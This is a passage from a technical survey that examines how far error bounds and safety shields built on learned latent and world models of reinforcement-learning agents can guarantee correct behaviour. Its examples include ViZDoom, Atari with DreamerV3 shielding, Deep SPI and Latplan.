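Merging states can cause this kind of error. Suppose crossing an area always takes 400 steps, so the discounted value is 0.99^400, or about 0.018. If the encoder gives the whole area one code, the latent model cannot track the agent's progress, so at best it can let the agent leave with probability 1/400 at each step. The average crossing still takes 400 steps, but some are much shorter, and discounting gives these so much more weight that the value rises to about 0.20. It is unclear whether this happened in the grid world.

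The life counter may also have contributed to the errors. In the training runs described in the appendix, the WAE-DQN agents had only one life. With three, five or seven lives, the counter would start at a value that the encoder never received in training, which violates the theorem's coverage requirement. The only single-life prediction was also by far the best in the grid world, though it was still 1.8 times too high.

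An odd result in the measurements fits this explanation. Going from one life to three raised the success rate but cut the discounted value from 0.075 to 0.010. Extra lives shouldn't slow down games that the agent would have won with one life, so either the planner chose slower routes or the policies acted differently with an unfamiliar number of lives.

### How good the ViZDoom result is

In ViZDoom, the first two predictions were within about 3 percent of the measured values. With 20 enemies, the prediction was 26 percent too high, but just within the reported spread of the measurement. The researchers kept the latent models and policies unchanged as they added enemies, so the predictions presumably fell only because the entrance function changed.

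The paper links the better predictions to lower transition losses. Three of the four losses are lower in ViZDoom than in the grid world, and the fourth is nearly the same. But two environments are too few to tell whether the losses explain the difference. Health also varies naturally during training in ViZDoom, so the problem with the life counter doesn't arise. The journeys are shorter too, at roughly 130 steps per win, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

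The agreement was observed in test games and is much closer than a transition loss between 0.32 and 0.48 could guarantee. The loss estimates also apply to the training conditions, so they don't formally cover the tests with 14 and 20 enemies.

Even an accurate discounted value does not show how often the agent fails, because it combines the risk of failure with the time that success takes. With eight enemies, the agent fails in about 11 percent of games, but a reader cannot work out that rate from the computed value of 0.242.

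### When one frame is not enough

Atari agents usually receive four frames at once, but the ViZDoom agent receives only one. Delgrange and colleagues argue that the velocity, angle and health make up for this, so that the observation is Markovian. This claim seems too strong, because an enemy behind the agent can attack at the next step without appearing in any of these inputs.

The error bounds allow any encoder that preserves the labels, including one that uses only the visible part of the state, so they don't depend on this claim. If the next code depends on a hidden enemy, the latent model predicts that code less well, and the transition loss rises. Hidden enemies still limit the policy, because two situations with the same observation have the same code. The agent has to treat them alike, even if it saw an enemy run behind it a moment ago.

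Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, adapted the auto-encoder to environments with hidden information. Their agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given all its observations and actions so far. After an action a and a new observation o, the exact rule for updating a belief b is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s, a) / c.

The sum is the probability of the next state s′, predicted from the old belief. O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in that state, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

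Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to an enemy standing behind it. It turns around and sees nobody. An enemy there would be visible 80 percent of the time and hidden by a pillar otherwise. Assuming the enemy hasn't moved, the new probability is 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.08.

The exact rule requires the environment's probabilities and a sum over all its states. Avalos and colleagues replace the environment with a latent model and the rule with a network. They train three components in turn:

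- **The latent model** learns from pairs of a true state and an observation. Treating each pair as a single state makes the observation part of the state, so the existing auto-encoder can learn the model.
- **The belief network** takes the old belief, the action and the new observation, and produces the new belief. Training brings its output close to the exact rule in the latent model.
- **The policy** chooses actions from the numbers that describe the belief.

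Training needs the true state. A simulator can supply it, for example from a game's memory, and extra sensors can measure it on a laboratory robot. After training, the agent works from its observations alone. Recurrent networks also summarize the past and don't need the true state, but nothing guarantees that they keep the information the policy needs. For the learned beliefs, the researchers prove bounds on the difference between the expected reward in the latent model and in the real environment.

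The aim is a belief that supports a good policy, rather than a finite model for a model checker. The set of latent states can be finite, but the policy acts on beliefs, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. A model checker would have to track the latent state and the belief together, so it could not list all the combinations.

Limiting the agent to a finite memory would solve this. Carr and colleagues did so for environments whose probabilities they already knew, and one could try combining a finite-memory controller with a learned latent model. With the nine memory nodes they used in their largest environment, and as many codes as in ViZDoom, the combined model would have at most 147,456 states, about a tenth as many as the largest combined model in their own experiments.

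## How much do the error bounds guarantee at the measured values?

At the discount factor the researchers used, γ = 0.99, the published losses are too large for the bounds to guarantee anything about a probability. For properties that depend only on labels, the average error is at most γ L_P / (1 − γ), which is 99 times the transition loss L_P. The lowest published transition loss is 0.131, for LunarLander, which gives a bound of about 13. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound would hold even for a model with made-up transition probabilities.

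| Task | Transition loss | Bound on the average error at γ = 0.99 | Horizon at which the bound reaches 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 13 | 8.6 steps |
| MountainCar | 0.382 | 38 | 3.6 steps |
| CartPole | 0.400 | 40 | 3.5 steps |
| Pendulum | 0.540 | 53 | 2.9 steps |
| Acrobot | 0.649 | 64 | 2.5 steps |
| ViZDoom rooms | 0.320–0.481 | 32–48 | 3.1–4.1 steps |
| Grid-world rooms | 0.481–0.778 | 48–77 | 2.3–3.1 steps |

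The last column shows the effect of lowering the discount factor. The horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count, or 100 when γ is 0.99. The bound falls below 1 only when the horizon is shorter than 1 + 1/L_P. For LunarLander, the horizon would have to be less than nine steps, but a landing takes far longer.

The transition loss would have to be about 0.001 to guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The loss in LunarLander is 130 times higher, and the loss in the best ViZDoom model is more than 300 times higher.

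A transition loss of 0.001 can cause an error of about 0.1 in the predicted success probability. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, and one episode in ten contains a single critical step at which the agent is always hit. The latent model predicts that this step is safe, but is perfect everywhere else. It is completely wrong in one step out of 1,000, so the transition loss is 0.001. But it misses a failure in 10 percent of episodes, so its success probability is 0.1 too high before discounting.

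Actual errors can still be far smaller than the bounds. With eight enemies in ViZDoom, the computed and measured values differed by less than 0.01. In LunarLander, the bound on the error in discounted reward is about 1,300 at worst, even though that reward can vary by only 100 units. The measured gap was 0.04. This gap compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but the model still predicted the average reward much more accurately than the bound guarantees.

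### From the average state to the start of the game

The bound above is an average over all the states the agent visits. For the start of a game, the work on rooms by Delgrange and colleagues provides only a weaker bound:

|V − V̄| ≤ N × L_P / (1 − γ),

where V is the true discounted probability of success, V̄ is the computed one, and N is the average episode length. If an average LunarLander episode lasted 100 steps, this bound would be about 1,300. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a loss of 0.00001.

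The factor N appears because the agent visits the reset state, where each episode starts, only once per episode. The proof must cover the case where the error is zero in every other state and the whole average comes from this one.

That worst case can't actually occur, because an error at the start must come from wrong predictions later in the same episode. Adding up these predictions directly gives a tighter bound. Suppose that an episode that ends without success counts as a failure, as Delgrange and colleagues assume in some of their proofs. Nothing after the reset then matters. At each step, a wrong prediction changes the computed probability by at most the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next codes. Over an average episode, these distances add up to N × L_P, so

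|V − V̄| ≤ N × L_P.

In the mistaken model of the four-state game, the chance of a threat is 0.10 instead of the true 0.12. With γ at 0.99, the model gives a discounted risk of 0.308 and the true value is 0.394, an error of 0.086. An average episode lasts ten steps if the final state and the reset count as one step each. The agent spends 7.14 of these steps in the clear state, where the distance is 0.02, so L_P is 0.0143. At the start, the published bound on this error is therefore 14.3, and the tighter bound is 0.143.

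This improvement by a factor of 100 would make the bound useful for models with very small losses. With episodes of 100 steps, a loss of 0.001 would guarantee an error of at most 0.1. But the bound would still not be useful for the published models. Even if a LunarLander episode lasted only ten steps, the tighter bound would be 1.3.

### A coin toss with a loss of 0.5

The estimator could be part of the problem because it averages one minus the probability of the observed next code, which tends to overstate the loss.

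Suppose a fair coin decides the next code. A perfect model gives each side a probability of 0.5, so its true loss is zero. The estimator adds 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the model's estimated loss is 0.5. A model that always predicts heads has a true loss of 0.5. The estimator adds 0 for heads and 1 for tails, so its estimated loss is also 0.5, and the estimated loss doesn't distinguish the two models. With ten equally likely outcomes, a perfect model would have an estimated loss of 0.9.

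The true loss compares the model's prediction with the entire distribution of next codes, while the estimator compares it with one outcome at a time and then averages the results. Delgrange and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, to prove that this average is never smaller than the true loss.

How much the estimate overstates the loss depends on how random the real environment is. If a state and an action determine the next state, the estimate does not overstate the loss. This is true even if the model merges states with different futures into one code. Merging them raises the true loss, because the loss compares each original state separately with the prediction for its code.

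The estimator's bias can therefore explain very little in four of the five control tasks. In the standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, only the starting position is random, so their true losses should be close to the published figures of 0.38 to 0.65. LunarLander adds slight random variation to the engines. Enemies behave randomly in the grid world and ViZDoom, so the losses there could be substantially overstated.

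With a simulator that can save and restore its state, researchers could put an upper limit on how much the estimator overstates the loss. They would run the same step twice from the same saved state and record how often the two next codes differ. The estimator can overstate the loss by at most the average of this disagreement rate. For example, if two repetitions of a ViZDoom step disagreed 20 percent of the time on average, an estimate of 0.32 would mean a true loss between 0.12 and 0.32, ignoring sampling error. With many repetitions per step, researchers could estimate the true distribution of next codes and avoid most of the bias.

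The bound for the best ViZDoom model would fall to 0.1 only if randomness accounted for more than 99 percent of the estimated loss. This is possible in principle, but the published figures provide no evidence for it.

### How many samples a useful guarantee needs

Only about 15,000 independent steps are needed to estimate the transition loss with a margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. But the bound multiplies this margin by 99 as well, so sampling error alone adds a margin of 0.99 to the value, which is almost the entire range of a probability.

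Delgrange and colleagues also calculate how many steps would keep the sampling error in the value itself small. Their formula gives about 1.5 million steps for a margin of 0.1 and about 147 million for 0.01. These steps must be independent draws from the agent's long-run behaviour. The researchers cite algorithms that can produce them even when the transition probabilities are unknown, but one draw may require many simulated steps.

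The published bound for the start needs far more data because it divides by the share of steps at which the environment resets. When episodes are long, this share is small, so a slight error in it changes the result a lot. With an estimated loss of 0.32 and episodes of 100 steps, achieving a margin of 0.01 would take about 2 × 10^15 steps, or 64 years at a million steps per second. Even with a loss close to zero, it would take almost two trillion steps.

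All this sampling makes the bound precise but doesn't make it small. After 147 million steps, the bound for a ViZDoom model with an estimated loss of 0.32 would still be about 32.

Estimating a single probability from the start of the game takes far fewer steps by playing the game repeatedly. Each game gives a number between 0 and 1, which is γ^t if the agent succeeds after t steps and 0 if it fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 185 independent games is within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. In ViZDoom, where a win takes roughly 130 steps, 185 games would take about 24,000 steps.

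This argument gives a better guarantee for the existing ViZDoom experiment than the transition loss does. If the measured value of 0.234 comes from 150 games, as the success rates suggest, the true value is within 0.11 of it with 95 percent confidence. The computed value of 0.242 is then at most 0.12 from the true value. The transition losses for the same model give a bound of at least 32.

In theory, the transition loss has the advantage of covering all properties in the logic at once. But researchers can also reuse the same recorded games to test many properties. About 530 games are enough to test 1,000 properties chosen in advance, with a margin of 0.1 for each and 95 percent confidence for all of them together.

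Recordings are less useful when the plan changes. In the work on rooms, the latent models let a planner compare routes the agent has never taken, including routes through maps with more rooms. Someone could measure the chosen route's value afterwards by playing, but choosing the route requires a model. A good bound would be most valuable for making this choice, though it also needs the most assumptions here.

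### What goes wrong without the assumptions

All of the bounds assume exact labels, which a simulator can supply. A robot with a camera would need a detector to produce the labels from images. If the detector is wrong in one frame out of 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 12 percent of 130-step runs contain at least one wrong label. One wrong label can make a failed run count as a success, and the transition loss would not reveal this, because it compares codes that already contain the wrong label. The latent policy also uses the label bits to choose actions, so the robot would need the detector during operation as well as during verification.

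The guarantees also depend on the agent repeatedly resetting and starting again from the same distribution of states. As Delgrange and colleagues explain, without ergodicity the guarantees apply only to the sets of states that the agent never leaves after entering them. For example, a robot that crosses a warehouse once and then stays at its charging station spends all its time there in the long run. A model that is perfect at the station but wrong about the whole journey therefore has a transition loss of zero.

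Simulated episodes satisfy the assumption by construction, but those of a robot in continuous use might not. If each delivery starts where the last one ended, a bad delivery can put the robot in an unusual position for the next one, so the starts are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution. One could treat the whole working day as a single episode, but the bound for the start grows with episode length.

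The losses are also averages over the states that the latent policy visits, which makes rare dangers hard to detect. In the earlier example with one critical step in 1,000, a sample of 15,000 steps would contain about 15 such steps. They would raise the estimated loss by 0.001, well within the margin of 0.01. If a danger comes up once in 100,000 steps, the sample has an 86 percent chance of not containing it.

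The bound for individual states gets looser as visits become rarer, and a state the agent never visits during measurement has no bound. The agent could end up in such a state if someone later changes the starting position, or briefly takes control and leaves the agent somewhere it would not have gone by itself.

### Entering a room differently than in training

The bound for a journey through several rooms also needs the correction factor for changed entries. In the final version's appendix, this factor is still the largest ratio of entry probabilities raised to the power of the number of original states, which makes the formula unusable even for very small rooms. A room of 20 by 20 cells with only the agent and one adversary has 160,000 states from their positions alone. To keep the factor below 2, every entry probability would have to match its training value to within about four parts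 in a million.

The exponent comes from a 1993 theorem about Markov chains, which allows every transition probability to change. In a room, only the entry probabilities change, while the policy and the room's rules stay the same. The long-run share of time in a state is the average number of visits per episode divided by the average episode length. If each entry state's probability changes by at most a factor of r, so does each of these averages. Their ratio therefore changes by at most a factor of r², however many states the room has.

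For entry probabilities that differ by 1 percent, this gives a factor of 1.02, instead of about 21,000 for a room with 1,000 states.

The smaller factor still depends on how similar the agents entering a room under the planner are to those that entered it in training. Suppose half of the agents were wounded on entry in training, and four in five are under the planner. The share of healthy agents falls from 50% to 20%, a ratio of 2.5, so the factor is 2.5², or 6.25. If the planner sends the agent into a room in a condition that never occurred there in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

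For the published models, the correction factor makes little practical difference because the transition losses are already too high. Suppose the entrance function is perfect, the agent enters every room exactly as in training, and an average ViZDoom game lasts 130 steps. Even with the lowest of the four transition losses, the published bound for the whole journey would be above 4,000, and adding up the errors along the episode would give about 42.

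### The losses as a measure of confidence

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez describe the bounds in their 2023 paper as a "confidence metric", meaning that a lower loss should give more confidence that results from the latent model carry over to the original environment. They don't claim that the bounds are close to the true error. The latent policies recover the original policies' performance, which they take as evidence that the codes keep the relevant information.

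A low loss is weak evidence by itself, because a model can achieve one by leaving out almost everything. For example, a game might always last 100 steps, after which the agent wins with probability 0.9 and loses otherwise. A latent model with only three codes, for "playing", "won" and "lost", could predict at each step that play continues with probability 0.99. Its transition loss would be about 0.02, less than a sixth of LunarLander's, but the discounted probability of winning would be 0.45 in the model and 0.33 in the game. An agent that used only these codes would also have to behave the same way throughout the game.

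The recovered performance helps rule out such a model. An agent with only one code for all of normal play would do badly in most games, so a latent policy that scores as well as the original must use different codes for many of the situations that matter.

The latent policy runs in the real environment using only the encoder and its own rule for choosing actions, so the latent model's transition probabilities could be badly wrong without affecting the score. A good score therefore supports the choice of codes but not the transition probabilities between them, and a model checker's answer depends on both.

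A good average return can also hide rare failures. Delgrange and colleagues averaged the returns over 30 episodes. A policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes has a 21 percent chance of completing 30 episodes without a failure.

The published results also do not show that a lower loss means a more accurate model. Among the five control tasks, LunarLander has the lowest loss and the smallest gap between predicted and measured reward, but Acrobot has the highest loss and the second-smallest gap. The tasks are also hard to compare because they differ in their rewards, episode lengths and randomness.

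A better test would compare several latent models of the same environment and check whether those with lower losses also predict failures more accurately. The 2023 experiments included five training runs for each task, enough for a small test of this kind, but the published verification results cover only one model per task.

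## What can be checked when a learned image model is too large to list?

The latent models that Delgrange and colleagues verified had at most 16,384 codes each. World models, the learned simulators in which some agents practise Atari games, have far too many states for any computer to visit them all. Researchers can simulate a sample of such a model's futures, or search it for a single path to a goal, but neither method covers everything that could happen.

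### A discrete code with a continuous memory

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, the first agent to reach human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour entirely inside a world model. In each run, the agent received 50 million frames from the real game and practised on 468 billion imagined states.

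The state of the world model consists of a code and a memory, a list of 600 real numbers. At each step, the model does the following:

1. Compute the new memory from the old memory, the old code and the action.
2. Predict the new code from the new memory alone.
3. If the agent is playing the real game, replace the prediction with a code computed from the memory and the current frame.

The code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows 32^32 = 2^160 codes, or about 1.5 × 10^48. During training, DreamerV2 generated about 540,000 imagined states per second. At that rate, visiting every code once would take almost 10^35 years.

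Most of these codes never occur. Each run has 50 million real frames, so at most 50 million codes can appear in real play, and a model checker might be able to handle a list of that length.

The memory is the bigger obstacle. DreamerV2 receives one frame at a time, so in Pong only the memory can hold the ball's direction. The probabilities of the next code depend on the memory, so a state of the model has to include both the code and the memory. The memory consists of 600 real numbers, which have infinitely many possible values. Even at 16 bits per number, there would be 2^9600 combinations. Different histories will rarely produce exactly the same memory, so a list of visited states would be little more than a transcript of the recorded games, like the extracted Boxing machine.

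One could round the model's memory, as Koul and colleagues did with their networks, but would then have to measure how well the rounded model predicts the game.

Making the model more like the small verified ones may also reduce its performance. Hafner and colleagues tried binary variables, which the verified models use, and got worse results. When they stopped using frame reconstruction to train the model's states, performance fell in 51 of the 55 games. The Doom models of Delgrange and colleagues did not use reconstruction, but leaving it out may not work as well in a design like DreamerV2's.

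Reconstruction has its own weakness, which is that it can miss small but important objects. DreamerV2 did poorly in Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction error. The model could omit a small projectile that kills the player for the same reason.

### Simulating futures before each action

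A program can estimate the risk from the current state without a list of states, by using the model to simulate many possible futures and counting how many go wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield this way with DreamerV3, the successor of DreamerV2. It looks ahead 30 steps, or about two seconds of play, without an emulator, whereas the shield that Giacobbe and Kroening's group built looks ahead five steps in the real emulator.

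The world model also learns to predict a cost, which is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The training data for this prediction come from labels that Giacobbe and Kroening's group wrote for the emulator. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. Start from the current state of the world model and simulate 512 futures of 15 steps each, beginning with the proposed action.
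2. Add up the predicted costs in each future, with later costs counting for less.
3. Add an estimate of the costs after step 15. Two networks called safety critics each produce one, and the shield uses the lower.
4. Count the future as safe if the total is below the cost of a single violation at step 30.
5. Let the action through if at least 99 percent of the futures are safe. Otherwise, use an action from a backup policy, which has learned inside the model to keep costs low.

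At most five of the 512 futures may look unsafe. The critics extend the look-ahead without simulating all 30 steps, over which the model's errors would build up.

Unlike the emulator-based shield, this one never tests the replacement action. It assumes that the backup policy has learned to provide a safe one.

### How accurate the model must be

The shield is meant to establish that, if the agent keeps following its own policy, it will avoid every unsafe state for the next 30 steps with probability at least 0.9. The threshold of 0.99 leaves a margin ε of 0.09 for estimation errors.

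Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, under two conditions. The number of simulated futures must be at least

(2/ε²) × ln(2/δ),

and in every state, the distance between the true and the predicted distribution of next states must be at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps.

With 512 futures, the first condition gives only about 75 percent confidence for each check, or about 87 percent if only overestimates of safety matter.

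The second condition is much harder to meet. With ε at 0.09 and n at 30, the limit is 0.003. The formula for the number of futures reserves half of ε for sampling error, so the model's errors may add up to at most 0.045 over 30 steps. That is 0.0015 per step, measured in the same way as the transition loss. The lowest transition loss in the verified models was 0.131, about 87 times as high. The 0.131 may overstate the true loss, but it is also an average over visited states, and this theorem requires the limit to hold in every state.

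Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Training DreamerV3 reduces a related distance, and they rely on this "in the hope that we may use the results". But a small training error doesn't establish that the condition holds.

They also calculate how much data would guarantee it in an environment with a short list of states. Suppose the agent has four actions and each can lead to four next states. At 95 percent confidence and a limit of 0.003, the agent would have to try each action about 11 million times in a single state, but in Atari it may never see the same state twice.

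The theorem also assumes that the shield simulates all n steps and detects every violation. The actual shield simulates 15 steps and relies on the critics for the rest, and the theorem doesn't cover their errors. In the models that Delgrange and colleagues verified, the labels are part of the code, but this model predicts them, so it could predict a collision correctly and still assign it a low cost.

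Even a guarantee that held exactly would offer only modest assurance over a whole game. If each stretch of 30 steps were safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the agent would complete 1,000 steps without a violation about 3 percent of the time.

### Violations during training

The experiments used five games with sticky actions. A method based on sampling can handle the randomness these actions add. The table shows the number of violations during 10 million training steps. The Lagrangian agent is a version of DreamerV3 trained with a penalty for violations instead of a shield. IQN and Rainbow are well-known agents without a world model.

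| Game | What counts as unsafe | DreamerV3 | With shield | Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | Being hit, overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | Stepping out of bounds, shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
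| Kung-Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, the shield cut violations by 97 percent in Kung-Fu Master and 92 percent in Double Dunk, but only 21 percent in Enduro. In Enduro, both agents without a world model had fewer violations than the shielded one. Goodall and Belardinelli don't know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game.

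The shield didn't lower the score. In Seaquest, the best score was 145,550 points with the shield and 4,860 without it. The player stays alive by avoiding hits and not running out of oxygen, so safety and reward largely coincide in these games.

Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The counts also include early training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy had learned very little, so they don't measure the finished agent's violation rate.

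The counts are still high for an agent with a safety guarantee. In Enduro, one step in 76 was unsafe on average. If 90 percent of all 30-step stretches were safe, the others would contain about four unsafe steps each on average. This is possible, because a crash may last several steps, but the published totals don't show whether the unsafe steps were clustered this way.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, tested an earlier version of the shield that ran on DreamerV2 itself. Violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, again in one run each. That version's guarantee applied only when the model's probabilities were exactly right.

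The idea also works outside Atari. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested three variants in Safety Gym, where simulated robots use images to navigate around hazards. The variants had 41 to 63 percent fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, but also collected less reward.

In these tasks, the shortest route often leads through a hazard. With the original shield, the agent kept trying to take that route and the shield kept braking. The new variants therefore also penalise the agent's own policy for unsafe behaviour. The theorem in this version covers continuous states, and its accuracy condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the Atari settings, the new condition would again limit the error to 0.0015 per step.

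### What Deep SPI guarantees

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) also applies the reward and transition losses from DeepMDP, which underlie the bounds for the verified models, to the full set of Atari games. It uses them to guarantee safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that an update to the policy doesn't make its expected reward much worse. The guarantee doesn't cover avoiding unsafe states.

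A policy update can go wrong when the encoder has merged two states that looked equivalent only under the old policy. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze to show this. The agent usually ends up in an upper corridor and occasionally in a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns the same small reward, but moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor and causes a much larger loss in the lower one.

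An agent that always moves right can safely give both endings the same code. If it then discovers the large reward and starts moving up, it does so in both corridors, and its average reward falls.

The main theorem limits the damage from an update made inside the model:

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

ζ = N × (L_R/γ + K L_P) × (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

N is again the average episode length, and L_R and L_P are the losses under the old policy. K is a bound on how quickly values can change across the latent space. D is the largest factor by which the update raises the probability of any action, and it must stay below 1/γ. If γ is 0.99, a single update may make an action at most about 1 percent more likely.

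As with the verified models, long episodes make the bound very loose. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the reward loss is zero, K is 1 and L_P is only 0.001. Then ζ is at least 200, even for a tiny update. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards of any two policies differ by at most 200 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

The practical algorithm doesn't enforce the limit on D either. It builds on PPO, a standard training method that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy but doesn't forbid them. Most of the experiment's settings came from the software cleanRL, whose usual Atari settings remove this incentive only when a change exceeds 10 percent.

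The latent space is continuous, so its states can't be listed. Each state consists of the numbers that the image-processing layers compute from four stacked frames, and the model predicts the next state with a mixture of five normal distributions. The theorem would also apply to a finite latent space, but the Atari experiments didn't use one.

In the maze, which the agents saw as raw pixels, PPO merged the two endings and earned about 4.8, while Deep SPI kept them apart and earned about 8. Across 57 Atari games with sticky actions and random starts, Deep SPI scored higher overall than PPO, with or without the DeepMDP losses, and had lower transition losses than the DeepMDP version. A variant that improved its policy using only imagined play made progress in several games but had a lower median score than the other agents.

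If the reward were −1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the theorem would limit how much riskier an update could make the policy. That limit would be relative to the old policy, so a dangerous policy could remain just as dangerous. Delgrange and colleagues mention shielding and other formal methods as future uses of such a model.

### Planning in puzzles without listing their states

Some tasks only require finding one way to reach a goal. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) presents Latplan, a system that solves puzzles from images alone. Latplan learns from pairs of images showing the puzzle before and after a legal move, with no description of the move. Given an image of the start and one of the goal, it produces a sequence of images leading from one to the other.

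Asai and Fukunaga use an autoencoder to turn each image into a string of bits. They treat each bit as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false, because classical planning programs work with states described by propositions. Nobody specifies what each one should mean.

The puzzles themselves are fairly small. The 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a three-by-three frame, has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, half of which are reachable from any start. A code needs at least 19 bits to give each arrangement its own string. Lights Out on a four-by-four grid has 2^16 = 65,536 patterns and needs at least 16 bits. The Tower of Hanoi with four disks has only 3^4 = 81 states, so seven bits would be enough.

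The first version of Latplan required images of every legal move in the puzzle, which a separate program generated. The 8-puzzle has 967,680 such moves across all arrangements, and each became an action in the planner's input. With this list, Latplan found a shortest solution even for an 8-puzzle that needs 31 moves. But this version still needs every transition to be listed, and a model checker could have used the same list.

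The second version learns from a small part of the moves. One network sorts these moves into at most 128 types and learns what each type changes in the code. For the 8-puzzle, one such network sorted the moves into 98 types. A second network learns which moves are legal. The training images contain no illegal moves, so it has to learn from legal moves and from a mixture of legal and illegal ones that the first network generates. A third network rejects impossible states, such as an arrangement with two copies of the same tile.

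A search algorithm then starts from the code of the first image, applies every type of move, discards the results the networks reject, and continues from the most promising one. It considers at most 128 successors at a time, however many codes are possible, and stops when it reaches the goal.

Asai and Fukunaga tested the plans with separate programs that encode the rules of each puzzle. They tried 100 problems made by taking 7 random steps away from the goal and 100 made by taking 14, with a time limit of three minutes. The last two columns of the table give the learned model's errors. The figures for impossible moves leave out moves that lead to a state the third network rejects.

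| Puzzle | Solved, 7 steps | Solved, 14 steps | Legal moves rejected | Impossible moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 72 | 6 | 1.55% | 6.15% |
| 8-puzzle with a photo of a mandrill | 100 | 9 | 1.10% | 2.93% |
| 8-puzzle with a photo of a spider | 94 | 29 | 1.22% | 4.97% |
| Lights Out | 100 | 59 | 0.03% | 1.64% |
| Lights Out with a distorted image | 96 | 75 | 0.02% | 1.82% |

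Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to the time limit, because the search must run the networks many times. They also link the weaker results on handwritten digits to errors in judging which moves are legal.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), a later journal version by Asai, Kajino and others, tests Latplan with the heuristics planners normally use to speed up search. It lists three limitations. The images must show everything relevant about the state, although they may be noisy. The goal must be a single state. The training images must be a uniform sample of the environment, which is hard to get when an agent can reach some states only through a long series of actions.

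### A robot setting the table

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that moves objects. For each action, the system receives a number identifying the action and the images before and after it. It first groups the images into states and records which actions connect them. A constraint solver then searches for a set of propositions and a rule for each action that together explain the recorded transitions. Each rule specifies when the action is possible and which propositions the action changes. Finally, a classifier learns to identify which propositions are true in an image.

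| Task | Actions | Recorded transitions | True states in the data | States found from images | Propositions | Distinct states after solving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking three identical blocks | 18 | 5,000 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Setting a table, simulated | 70 | 12,000 | 101 | 101 | 35 | 101 |
| Setting a table, real images | 64 | 3,000 | 71 | 111 | 35 | 71 |

The task has 101 recorded states, but its 35 propositions allow 2^35, or about 34 billion, combinations. The real images first produced 40 extra states because different images of the same situation received different codes. The solver merged these duplicates without contradicting any recorded transition.

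Ajith and Chamzas assume that actions have predictable results and that the recordings cover the states and transitions the test problems need. If the recordings never show an action in a certain state, the solver normally treats the action as impossible there, although it can make exceptions.

They tested 200 problems for each distance between start and goal and followed each plan in a hand-built map of the true states. All plans succeeded for the blocks and for the table with real images. For the simulated table, success fell as the distance grew, even though the rules reproduced every recorded transition exactly. The rules also make predictions for combinations that the recordings don't contain, and some of these must have been wrong.

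### A valid plan is only one path

A plan works if the moves along its own path are correct, even if the model used to find it is wrong elsewhere. For example, a model of the 8-puzzle could contain thousands of wrong moves and still produce a plan that avoids them. A simple program can confirm that the plan works by following it step by step.

A safety property such as "the robot never knocks over the glass" covers every path the robot might take, so no single example can establish it. Checking the model may raise a false alarm if the model includes an impossible move, but it may miss the only way to knock over the glass if the model leaves out a real one. Latplan's networks for the 8-puzzle rejected more than 1 percent of all legal moves, so a check of every path in that model could miss a real danger.

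Planning can still help disprove a safety property. Someone can set an unsafe state as the goal and, if the planner finds a path to it, try that path in the real environment. If the path works there, the unsafe state is reachable, regardless of the model's accuracy. If the planner finds no path, either the environment is safe or the model is incomplete.

The rules in STRIPS-WM are compact enough that a model checker could probably examine every path they allow. The result would apply to the real table only if the model contained everything that can happen there. The 101 states are a small part of the task, because five objects can be arranged in seven places in 2,520 ways, even if no two share a place.

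Accidents also create states that the model lacks. When Ajith and Chamzas ran the plans on a simulated robot arm, objects sometimes slipped or landed between the marked places. The classifier then became unreliable, and the robot could not recover.

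## What has been verified when people choose the finite states by hand?

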